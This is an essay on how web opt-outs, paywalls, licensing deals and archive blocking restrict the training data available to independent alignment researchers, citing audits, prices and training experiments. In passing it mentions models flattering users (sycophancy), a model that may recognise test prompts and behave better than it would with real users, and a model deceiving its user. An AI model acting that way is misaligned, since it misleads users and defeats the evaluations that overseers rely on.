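# The enclosure of training data and its consequences for independent alignment research

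## What counts as enclosed data, and which alignment research depends on it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. The rest is done by independent researchers, who work outside those companies at universities, nonprofits and public bodies, or alone. Both groups depend on data: the text models learn from, people's judgements of model answers, and records of what users ask. More and more of this material is behind paywalls, under licence or held inside the companies, so independent researchers may end up studying data that no longer resemble what real systems learn from and do.

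### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts step by step until the model does a task well. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Most of its knowledge and command of language come from this stage. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Developers typically start with demonstrations of good answers, then use preference data (records of which of two or more answers a person judged better) and add tasks that a program or a grader can mark. After deployment, the public uses the model and the company collects usage data, which record what people ask and what the model answers or does. The company can use those records in the next round of post-training.

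The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, which makes them a useful example. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists the sources used for OLMo 2. Pretraining used web pages, computer code, academic papers, mathematical text and proofs, and Wikipedia. A middle stage reused some of this and added instructions, curated mathematics, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. Post-training used separate curated datasets for demonstrations, preferences and checkable tasks.

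Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. At commercial developers, the smaller post-training set contains much of the expensive data, including expert annotation. This consists of labels, solutions or grading criteria that people with professional knowledge write to order.

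### From common land to closed data

The word "enclosure" comes from English farming. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, recounts how villagers once had rights to graze animals, grow crops and gather firewood on a local lord's land. Between roughly 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned these commons into private property, marked off by hedges and ditches, and most commoners lost their rights. Defenders of enclosure argued that consolidated farms would attract investment and produce more. Historians still dispute how large the gains were.

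In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, the legal scholar James Boyle (2003) applied the term to the twentieth-century expansion of intellectual property, which brought under private ownership many things that people had previously shared. The old argument for fencing land to prevent overuse mostly fails for information, because one person's reading of a text leaves just as much for the next. But as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, a test set loses its value once its answers leak into training data, so there are legitimate reasons to keep some data closed.

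In Williams's account, AI companies carry out the enclosure by appropriating the shared stock of human writing for profit. For research access, it is more useful to define enclosure narrowly, as turning data that outsiders could use into data they can use only by permission, payment or employment. The two senses are connected because websites that block AI companies often block academics too.

Usage data don't fit the definition neatly. Conversations with a commercial chatbot were never open, so strictly speaking nobody enclosed them, but some of them replace public exchanges. A programmer who would once have posted a question on a public forum may now ask a chatbot, and the exchange ends up on a company's servers. In that sense, new material is being enclosed even where the old archive stays open.

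Enclosure takes several forms, each with different workarounds. Technical blocking is the most visible. A website can put its pages behind a login, or use robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages they may fetch. Crawlers can ignore this file, but Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, honours it. Most open corpora, the collections of text used to train or study models, derive from that archive. A publisher's rule aimed at AI companies can therefore also reduce the data available to universities. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) warns that mass opt-outs could significantly reduce the supply of open data, and adds that much nominally open data already sits in gated repositories or unusable formats.

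A site's contract terms can forbid bulk copying of pages that anyone can read in a browser. Platforms also use contracts to collect rights over what their users write, which they can then sell to others. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google for 60 million dollars a year.

Exclusive licences would be the worst case for researchers because they shut out every other buyer, but they seem to be less common than non-exclusive ones. In the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected from announcements, company filings and press reports, most owners kept the right to sell the same data again, and buyers paid extra for exclusivity. The true share of exclusive licences is unknown because that record omits private deals. If most licences are non-exclusive, a university could in principle buy one too, and the obstacle would be price. At the 5,000 dollars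 a title that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report for HarperCollins books, a modest corpus of ten thousand books would cost 50 million dollars. Price has restricted access to scientific data before, as when the company Celera sold access to its human genome sequence.

Data that companies keep secret is harder to get than data for sale, because even a researcher with a generous grant cannot buy it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies hold: logs of user interactions, reports of safety incidents, the datasets and methods they use to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results.

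### Which research needs which data

How much the enclosure of data matters depends on the research question. Some studies need realistic data, meaning data that match the text, tasks and users of deployed systems. A dataset can be realistic in one of these respects and not in another. Genuine questions from computer science students, for instance, come from real users but not from a representative mix of them. Other studies need only a small artificial dataset that the researcher writes or generates.

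| Kind of research | Data it needs | Realistic data, or small artificial sets? |
|---|---|---|
| How pretraining text shapes behaviour | A whole corpus, and the means to alter it and train again | Artificial text can show that an effect is possible. A realistic corpus has to show that it happens in practice. |
| Reward modelling: training a second model to predict which answers people prefer | Preference data and expert annotation | Artificial preferences serve for studying how a model exploits a flawed reward. Realistic ones are necessary for finding the flaws that human judges introduce. |
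| Behavioural evaluation: putting prompts to a model and scoring its answers | Test prompts, and enough knowledge of the training text to rule out overlap | Small artificial sets, for showing that a model can misbehave. Realistic prompts, for estimating how often it does. |
| Interpretability of open-weight models: studying the computation inside models that anyone can download | Weights and a supply of prompts; training data and intermediate versions for questions about origins | Mostly small artificial sets. Tracing a behaviour back to its source takes the real training data. |
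| Audits of deployed systems | Usage data and incident reports | Realistic data only. |

The data needed to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depends on the question. An evaluator can write a few hundred prompts in which a user asserts something false and count how often the model agrees. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompts through a downloaded model and look for the internal activity that goes with agreement. Neither needs a company's records. But finding out whether human judges taught the model to flatter requires the preference data, or at least a set from similar people making similar comparisons. Measuring how often the model flatters people who ask about a medicine in actual use requires conversation logs.

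This division roughly fits the findings of *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which drew on a literature review and interviews with people in the field. Most evaluation work needed little more than sending prompts and reading the answers, while interpretability required inspecting and changing a model's internals. The paper dates from the time of GPT-4 and is about access to models, with training data as one item among many. But it also found that researchers who lacked information about a model's architecture or training often could not form hypotheses or explain their results, such as why a model had an ability they had observed.

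A model may recognise the contrived prompts in an artificial set as tests and behave better than it would with a user. Evaluation therefore probably needs realistic data more than the 2023 interviews suggest.

For audits, the bottom row of the table, closed data are the plainest obstacle, but perhaps not the only one. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. The companies already have the logs, so if access were the only constraint, they should publish more of this research than the universities do. Strauss and colleagues suggest that a company has little incentive to publicise findings that could hurt its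 own product. That makes outside access more valuable, but it also means that opening the data would not by itself produce the studies.

### Open weights are not open data

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed models in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures compare public releases, and companies may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models.

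A three-month gap is tolerable for much alignment research. But although researchers can run, alter and inspect a model's weights, they cannot recover the training corpus from them, apart from scattered passages that the model has memorised.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how much developers disclose about that corpus. They checked the documentation for 41 model releases against 24 requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average. For 23 of them, the developer gave the size of the pretraining data. For five, the developer adequately explained how it had acquired the data, and for one, it adequately identified the public datasets it used. None of the 27 came with the mix of subject areas or what an outsider would need to reconstruct the data.

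The other 14 releases, which came with substantial training code and data resources, averaged 16.1. Part of that difference comes from the method, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to sort the models and to score them. A release could also fail a requirement despite partial disclosure. The low scores for open-weight models are still informative, and the trend is not encouraging. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and their proportions, while its successors came with broader descriptions. Scores for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases from the same family, disclosure fell in 11 and rose in six. The audit does not cover the two current leaders, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, because its search closed in August 2026, before their weights came out.

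Missing pretraining data matters more because there is some evidence that post-training does not erase all of its effects. Islam and Zaman cite experiments by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still affected a model's behaviour after identical post-training, although the method also needed a further step later on. A researcher who sees an open-weight model deceive its user therefore cannot tell from the weights whether the behaviour came from the pretraining corpus or from the rewards used in post-training.

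Some models are fully open. *Olmo 3* (2025) released its exact training mixtures, a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens for pretraining, and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout training, along with smaller data samples for groups with little computing power. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release of a model trained on hardware from the chipmaker AMD, with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. These models are small by frontier standards, but they permit research that other downloadable models do not. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they internally represent, included Olmo models and the similarly open Apertus because their training data are known and their developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. For Google's Gemma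 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the study could compare only the models before and after post-training.

An independent researcher often has to choose between a model near the frontier whose training data are unknown and a smaller one whose data are public. Whether findings from the smaller model carry over to the frontier model is an empirical question.

### Three claims about outside researchers

Employees of frontier companies face less of this difficulty, and some researchers have taken jobs there for that reason. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, but argues that their safety work is failing to slow a dangerous race. Staff who follow this advice lose access to their company's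 data. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, has more than 200 million dollars in commitments from the Canadian and German governments, which will pay for staff and computers but won't entitle it to other companies' logs.

Staying at a frontier company may not solve the problem either. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, observes that most people now at frontier companies should expect not to be at the leading one when safety work matters most, because only one company can lead.

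Enclosure raises several worries, and evidence for one may count against another. The most extreme is that outsiders will have no realistic data at all. A single public collection that matched deployed systems in text, tasks and users would refute this for its kind of data. WildChat, a public set of conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT, is an obvious candidate. Access could well differ between kinds of data, with plenty of pretraining text available but no incident reports.

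A milder claim is that outsiders will have realistic data, but that it will be older and narrower than what the companies hold. Strauss and colleagues make this claim about usage data, calling the chat records open to researchers "old or overly aggregated". They also note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations while protecting privacy, covered users of the company's app but not businesses that build on its models. To test the claim, researchers can compare a proxy dataset (a public set that stands in for private data) with whatever the companies disclose about their own, and then check whether conclusions change when the data do. The second step is more important, because an outdated dataset does little harm if it still gives the right answer.

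It is also possible that a few chosen outsiders will have good access and the rest will not. This could happen alongside either of the other possibilities, because what a favoured evaluator sees may never reach a university laboratory. *Model access for third-parties* raises the same question about access to models rather than data. It suggests that giving access to three to five organisations might capture most of the benefit, or that the benefit might keep growing as more are added. A short list would probably be enough for checking a new model before release, but it would help much less with replication, which needs people whom the company did not pick. Selected researchers may not be free to publish, either. Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval.

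Selective access can be hard to observe. Commenters on the forum post knew that OpenAI had given the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, because METR had said so publicly. A METR employee was unsure what else the organisation could disclose about its access. One participant thought it sensible to keep quiet, since other groups would otherwise pester the companies for the same treatment. Another objected strongly.

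## How much of the web's text has been closed or licensed?

A crawler collects web pages for pretraining by requesting them from a site's server, much as a browser does. Robots.txt files, terms of service, network-level blocks and paywalls differ considerably in how much crawling they stop.

### How websites keep crawlers out

A crawler that follows the robots.txt convention first fetches the site's robots.txt file and checks it for its own name, such as CCBot for Common Crawl's crawler or GPTBot for the one OpenAI uses to gather training text. Under each name, the site's owner lists the parts of the site that the crawler should not visit, which may be all of it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) note in *Consent in Crisis* that the major search engines all respect the file, but that nobody can enforce it in court.

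The robots.txt format dates from the mid-1990s and lets site owners set rules by crawler, not by purpose. An owner who would allow academic research but not commercial training can't express that, and has to list each unwelcome crawler by name. Mistakes are common. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but didn't block its real crawler. Some owners instead use a wildcard that blocks every crawler, including academic ones.

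Blocking can also reduce a site's readership. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, explains that a publisher can keep its articles out of Google's Gemini chatbot by blocking the name Google-Extended, but that this does not keep them out of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. To avoid those, the publisher would have to block the crawler that indexes pages for search.

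The network company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025 (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). These come closer than older signals to naming a purpose. With a line such as "ai-train=no" in robots.txt, an owner refuses training but still lets crawlers fetch the pages.

A site's terms of service are in ordinary language, so they can allow non-commercial copying and forbid all other copying, a distinction robots.txt cannot express. Most crawlers ignore the terms, so they deter copying mainly through the threat of a later lawsuit. That threat probably restrains a university with a cautious legal office more than a start-up in a hurry. The law on whether researchers may copy text despite such terms varies by country.

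A network-level block works without the crawler's cooperation. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that carries its traffic, recognises the crawler and refuses to send the page. The block fails when the crawler isn't recognised. A website administrator, commenting on Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, describes AI crawlers that responded to each block by moving to cloud services, commercial proxies and home internet connections. Archives and universities usually identify their crawlers accurately, which makes those crawlers the easiest to block.

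Paywalls stop people as well as machines, because the server sends the full text only to subscribers. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on about a quarter of the 2,000 largest sources of training text, but on only 1.6% of sites chosen at random.

### The 2024 audit

Longpre and colleagues studied how these restrictions changed over time on the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora derived from Common Crawl. They used two samples, the first made up of the about 3,950 sites that contributed the most tokens and the second of 10,000 sites drawn at random from the ten million that all three corpora share. For each site, they retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

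In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024 they restricted 5% to 7%, with C4 at the bottom of that range, and over 28% of the tokens from C4's most important sources. The steep rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which site owners could then list in robots.txt to block them. News sites added restrictions fastest, with the restricted share of tokens from large news sites rising from 3% to nearly 45% within a year.

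These figures overstate what researchers lost. Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it blocked any of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A site that blocked only OpenAI therefore counted as fully restricted, although Common Crawl could still copy it. Among C4's largest sources, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, blocks on Common Crawl 13.3%, and blocks on the Internet Archive 3.2%. A university that builds its corpora from Common Crawl would have lost about half as much text as the headline figure suggests.

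C4 also dates from an April 2019 crawl, and if a site blocks crawlers now, researchers keep the text in the copies they already have. They lose the site's later pages and the chance to collect the old ones again.

Terms of service restrict a much larger share, 45% of C4's tokens, but this figure is less certain. Longpre and colleagues extrapolated from samples, and their detailed estimate for C4 has a 95% interval from about 28% to 58%. The figure includes sites that forbid crawling in general as well as those that mention AI. Anyone willing to ignore the terms can still access most of this text.

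The blocking has probably spread since. A study cited by Lawenda found that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Press Gazette reports that in a more recent count of the 100 top news sites in the United States and Britain, 81% of the American sites and 77% of the British ones blocked AI training crawlers. The two counts used different lists of sites and crawlers, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast blocking grew.

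### Counting sites and counting words

A count of ordinary websites gives far lower figures. In October 2026 Lawenda visited the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 1.3% opted out of AI training, with national rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Nearly all did so through a robots.txt file that bars a named AI crawler from the whole site, or through a Content Signals line. Lawenda left out bans on all crawlers, but including them would have raised the range only to 1.19–4.03%.

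Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Suppose a small web has ten large sites with 10,000 words each and a thousand small ones with 1,000 words each. Three of the large sites and 25 of the small ones refuse AI crawlers.

| | Sites | Sites that refuse | Words | Words on sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 3 (30%) | 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) |
| Small | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 1,000,000 | 25,000 (2.5%) |
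| All | 1,010 | 28 (2.8%) | 1,100,000 | 55,000 (5%) |

The share of this web that is closed depends on how it is measured. It is 2.8% of sites, 5% of words, and 30% when only the most important sources are counted.

In the real data, too, the largest and most popular sites restrict crawling more often than others. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt files on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains and on 3.4% of the random sample. In Lawenda's crawl, sites on a list of the world's most popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. The two studies' results still don't match exactly, because the studies are two and a half years apart, cover different parts of the web and define a refusal differently. Which count matters to a researcher depends on the text they need. The closures would noticeably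 affect a study of news or forum discussions but hardly affect one of small business websites.

Lawenda also found that software and hosting companies had set 15% to 20% of the opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany by default. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, such companies had set 78% and 71%, nearly all of them through Shoptet, which supplies software for online shops. Shoptet opts shops out of AI training unless the owner changes the setting. Of 25 shops whose archived files Lawenda checked, 23 gained the opt-out line between August and mid-September 2026. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do.

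One supplier can therefore change the status of thousands of sites within weeks, and could change it back as quickly. Here the text is mostly from online shops, so the loss to alignment research is probably small. A similar default at a large blogging or forum company would matter more. Shoptet has settings for search, AI answers and AI training, but none for research. A university can still find these shops in Common Crawl, but it cannot train on their text if it respects the signal.

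### Why Common Crawl lists undercount refusals

Lawenda's own percentages are probably too low. Common Crawl honours robots.txt, so a list of sites taken from its archive omits many that block its crawler, CCBot.

Lawenda could measure the error for Slovakia because its registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains. In a random sample of 10,000 of them, 4.30% of the sites that responded opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third. Of the sampled sites, 2.75% of those missing from the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those on it. Other kinds of opt-out were about equally common in both groups. The size of the error in the other four countries is unknown.

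The 2024 audit mostly avoids this problem. Its corpora come from crawls that ended by June 2023, before most site owners began blocking crawlers, so the sample still includes sites that blocked them later. Anyone who repeats the audit with a newer corpus will have to correct for the missing sites, or the web will look more open than it is.

### Blocks aimed at companies also hit archives

Site owners also block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which are nonprofits, because AI companies can use what they collect. Among the sites in Lawenda's crawl that name AI crawlers in robots.txt, the share that also block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Longpre and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 research articles, in many fields, that refer to Common Crawl. A group that wants the missing pages has to pay for its own crawler, which faces the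 same blocks.

The Internet Archive is probably more important to alignment researchers as a record of what a page contained on a given date than as a source of training text. Its Wayback Machine, a public collection of over a trillion archived pages, supplied the old robots.txt files and terms of service for the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues. Without it, they could have measured the restrictions in place at the time, but not how much they had grown since 2016.

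News publishers are now blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, checked news sites' robots.txt files for names associated with these crawlers. In January 2026 they found 241 sites that blocked at least one, about 80% of them owned by the newspaper chain USA Today Co. By May the number had risen to 382, including 342 local outlets. Five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States own many of the sites.

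heise online's *Fighting AI training* describes this as an increase of more than 50% in about four months. Part of it may come from a wider search, because Deck and Tameez added crawler names and checked files outside the database they had used in January. Their sample also doesn't cover all local news, so it cannot give the share of American outlets that block the Archive.

The crawler names in these files are another source of error. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block a crawler called ia_archiverbot. But Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use a crawler by that name. Publishers that block this name may want to keep the Archive out, but the block may not stop its real crawler. Deck and Tameez included another disputed name in their count because publishers who block it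 believe it belongs to the Archive.

Some restrictions don't appear in robots.txt. The Guardian allows the Internet Archive's crawler but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API, which programs use to request data, and filters them from the Wayback Machine's search by address. The New York Times blocks the crawler at the network level as well as in robots.txt. According to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, the Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles. A search of the Wayback Machine for the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. newspaper, returns only a notice that the address is excluded.

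Publishers have little evidence that AI companies take their articles from the Wayback Machine. Deck, whom the Internet Archive quotes in its response to being blocked, found no publisher that could point to a particular case. But publishers would have trouble detecting the copying, because it would happen on the Archive's servers and wouldn't appear in their own logs. The Archive limits bulk downloads, monitors for scraping and permits only scholarly and research use of its collections. AI companies have certainly used articles from Common Crawl, because developers have widely trained models on C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which contain text from it.

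### The market for licensed text

Some owners close their sites to crawlers while selling the same text under licence. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 publicly known data deals from 2016 to 2025, though four of the entries are disputes in litigation, such as the one between the New York Times and OpenAI. News accounts for 26 of the 73, academic material for 15 and user-written content for 14. OpenAI is the buyer in 24.

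Only 16 entries come with a price. Six of those concern images or health data, which leaves ten for text.

| Seller | Buyer | Price in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | 250 million over five years |
| Taylor & Francis | Undisclosed | 65 million |
| Reddit | Google | 60 million a year |
| Wiley | A large technology company | 44 million |
| Yelp | Perplexity | 25 million |
| Reuters | Undisclosed | 22 million |
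| Axel Springer | OpenAI | At least 20 million |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | 10 million |
| X | Various | 2.5 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | 2,500 a book |

Jia and colleagues put the disclosed total at $677.3 million, about $500 million of it for text. This total doesn't measure the yearly market, because it adds five years of the News Corp deal to one year of the Reddit deal. It also uses the lowest figure wherever sources give a range and leaves out the 57 entries without a price. The HarperCollins figure is half the $5,000 per title that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report, which would make sense if the publisher and the author split the fee.

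Few of the people who wrote the text get any of this money. Six of the 73 deals share revenue with contributors, and of those, only the HarperCollins deal has a published amount. By early 2024 Reddit had made $203 million from data licences, and the volunteers who wrote the posts had received nothing.

Jia and colleagues did not record whether licences were exclusive, but they list both OpenAI and Google as buyers from each of Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Associated Press, and at least three companies as buyers from Wiley. These sellers evidently kept the right to sell again, which fits the earlier finding that most licences are non-exclusive.

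None of the entries record whether a buyer may share the text with outside researchers or whether the seller offers universities separate terms, and no university is among the named buyers. At the price Google pays, three years of Reddit posts would cost $180 million, nearly all of the roughly $200 million that governments have committed to Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. A seller might charge a nonprofit much less, but there is no public price list to budget from.

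Terms of service are more informative about research use than licensing deals. Longpre and colleagues found sites whose terms prohibit only commercial use but whose robots.txt files block some or all crawlers. These sites' terms permit academic copying, but the sites block academic crawlers, perhaps without their owners intending it.

### The publishers' case, and the reply

Publishers object first to the lack of consent. In July 2025 the hedge fund Alden Global Capital ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily newspapers, arguing that AI companies should ask permission and pay for the journalism they train on. The New York Times gave a similar reason for blocking the Internet Archive, saying the Archive offers Times articles to AI companies without authorisation.

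Publishers also fear losing readers to chatbots that answer questions from their articles. Some of the best evidence of such losses comes from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. A study cited in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) found that six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to comparable forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The evidence is weaker for news. Longpre and colleagues classified 1,000 conversations from WildChat and found that fewer than 1% seemed to concern news or current affairs, though news sites supply nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources. But those conversations ended in May 2024 and don't capture readers who stop at an AI summary in a search engine.

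Crawlers cost a site's owner money even when the owner wants to give the text away. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. The bandwidth used to download its images and other media had grown by half since January 2024. Wikimedia objected to the expense of serving crawlers, not to the copying of its content, which it offers for free.

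Commercial publishers also have income to protect. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) argues that they hope to sell their back catalogues to technology companies as training data. A free copy in a public archive makes that harder. Reddit was already selling its posts when it announced in 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive.

Critics of blocking usually accept much of this but object to the method. Noroozian and colleagues consider robots.txt and similar measures too crude because they block researchers, web archives and cultural institutions along with the companies. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, calls Common Crawl and the Internet Archive "collateral damage". Longpre said in BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight* that the largest companies can probably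 afford licences and have strong crawlers of their own. Small companies, archives, academics and nonprofits lose the most. If that is right, blocking widens the gap between frontier companies and independent researchers even when it fails to keep the companies out.

A publisher can answer that the archives don't separate commercial from public-interest use either. Common Crawl offers the same files to a doctoral student and to OpenAI, so a site owner who allows Common Crawl's crawler in effect gives both access. Noroozian and colleagues call for standards that at least distinguish AI, search and archiving crawlers. Such standards would spare the Internet Archive some unintended blocks, but they wouldn't reassure a publisher worried about what happens to the archive's copy. To address that worry, the archive would have to control who downloads the text and for what purpose.

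## Can alignment research be done on openly available text?

Much of the information on sites that block crawlers is still available elsewhere, because other sites quote, summarise and republish it. The harm to research therefore depends partly on how much worse a model becomes without the restricted pages. Researchers can measure this by training models that differ only in whether their text includes those pages.

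### What obeying opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages derived from Common Crawl. They removed sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had copied years earlier, when the sites still allowed it. The filtered corpus had 8% fewer tokens, close to the 5% to 7% that Longpre and colleagues found restricted in similar corpora. Researchers who keep using the old copies lose less text.

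Fan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8% and the one trained on unrestricted text averaged 42.5%. That lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which the first model scored five points higher. Without Winogrande, the unrestricted model leads by 0.3 points. Any overall loss in performance from obeying the opt-outs was too small for this experiment to detect.

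Removing a further 1,158 news publishers cut the text by another 4% and left the average at 42.6%. Republishing probably explains much of this. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of about 50 words with a New York Times article. Afterwards 0.267% did, mostly because other sites had copied the articles.

The model trained on filtered text did noticeably worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool language models. Both models were so weak that some of the ten general tests could hardly have revealed a loss from filtering. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, both scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The news questions came from a benchmark published in 2023, so they don't test what a model loses when its corpus lacks the news of 2025 and 2026.

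For specialised fields, Fan and colleagues used a cheaper method. They took a model trained only on permitted text and gave it a last stage of training, with or without restricted pages from one field. These are the results after 1.7 trillion tokens in all:

| Text in the last stage | Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | Health and science claims (Pinocchio) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted text only | 61.4% | 44.5% |
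| With restricted medical sites | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| With restricted news sites | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| With restricted maths and science sites | 61.6% | 45.6% |

Adding the medical sites raised the score on one test by 1.6 points and on the other by 2.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the maths and science pages raised the second score by 1.1 points, so part of the medical gain may be chance. There was also far more medical text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science. Some of the medical text is available elsewhere, because one of the restricted sites belongs to BioMed Central, an open-access publisher whose articles researchers can also get from public archives.

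A loss of two points could matter in a study of medical advice but would make little difference to most alignment research. The larger limitation is that Fan and colleagues tested the models' knowledge, while alignment researchers mostly want to know how models behave.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A site that admits crawlers hasn't necessarily licensed its text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard, including only text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rules out licences limited to non-commercial use. It also excludes text written by language models trained on unlicensed material, because the legal status of such text is unsettled.

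The resulting dataset, collected in late 2024, is 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Nearly two-thirds of it is computer code, most of which was filtered out before training. The filtered text came to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

Kandpal and colleagues checked the licences of the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept only the domains where the licence covered everything. They did this because people often repost copyrighted material under an open licence they have no right to grant, and an open licence on a web page may cover only a photograph.

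Openly licensed text is also an odd sample of human writing. Patents make up over a third of the filtered corpus, though Kandpal and colleagues reduced them to 4% of the training mixture. Academic papers from a single collection make up 27% of that mixture. News makes up 0.04% and comes from about twenty small outlets. Personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sport are scarce.

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. Their corpus beat three earlier openly licensed ones on every test. FineWeb, a web corpus with no licence filter, did best on most tests. The licensed text did better than FineWeb on academic knowledge and worse on everyday common sense, as expected from its mix of sources.

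They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of similar size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests and was especially strong at programming. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 2 and other comparable models.

Those rivals date from 2023 and 2024, so the Comma models are roughly three years behind current ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger, beat the Comma models on most tests. But Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of licensing from the effect of training on far more tokens.

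The supply of openly licensed text would also become a problem for longer training runs. Training on two trillion tokens already meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. A run as long as Olmo 3's, at about six trillion tokens, would go through the filtered corpus 13 times on average. The supply is growing, though, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

### What the documented corpora contain

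Most fully documented corpora don't meet this licensing standard. Anyone can download and inspect them, but most of the people who wrote the text have not given permission.

| Corpus | Size | Contents and date | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix, used for Olmo 3 | 6 trillion tokens | Web pages, code, academic PDFs; released November 2025 | Free to download; no licence from most web authors |
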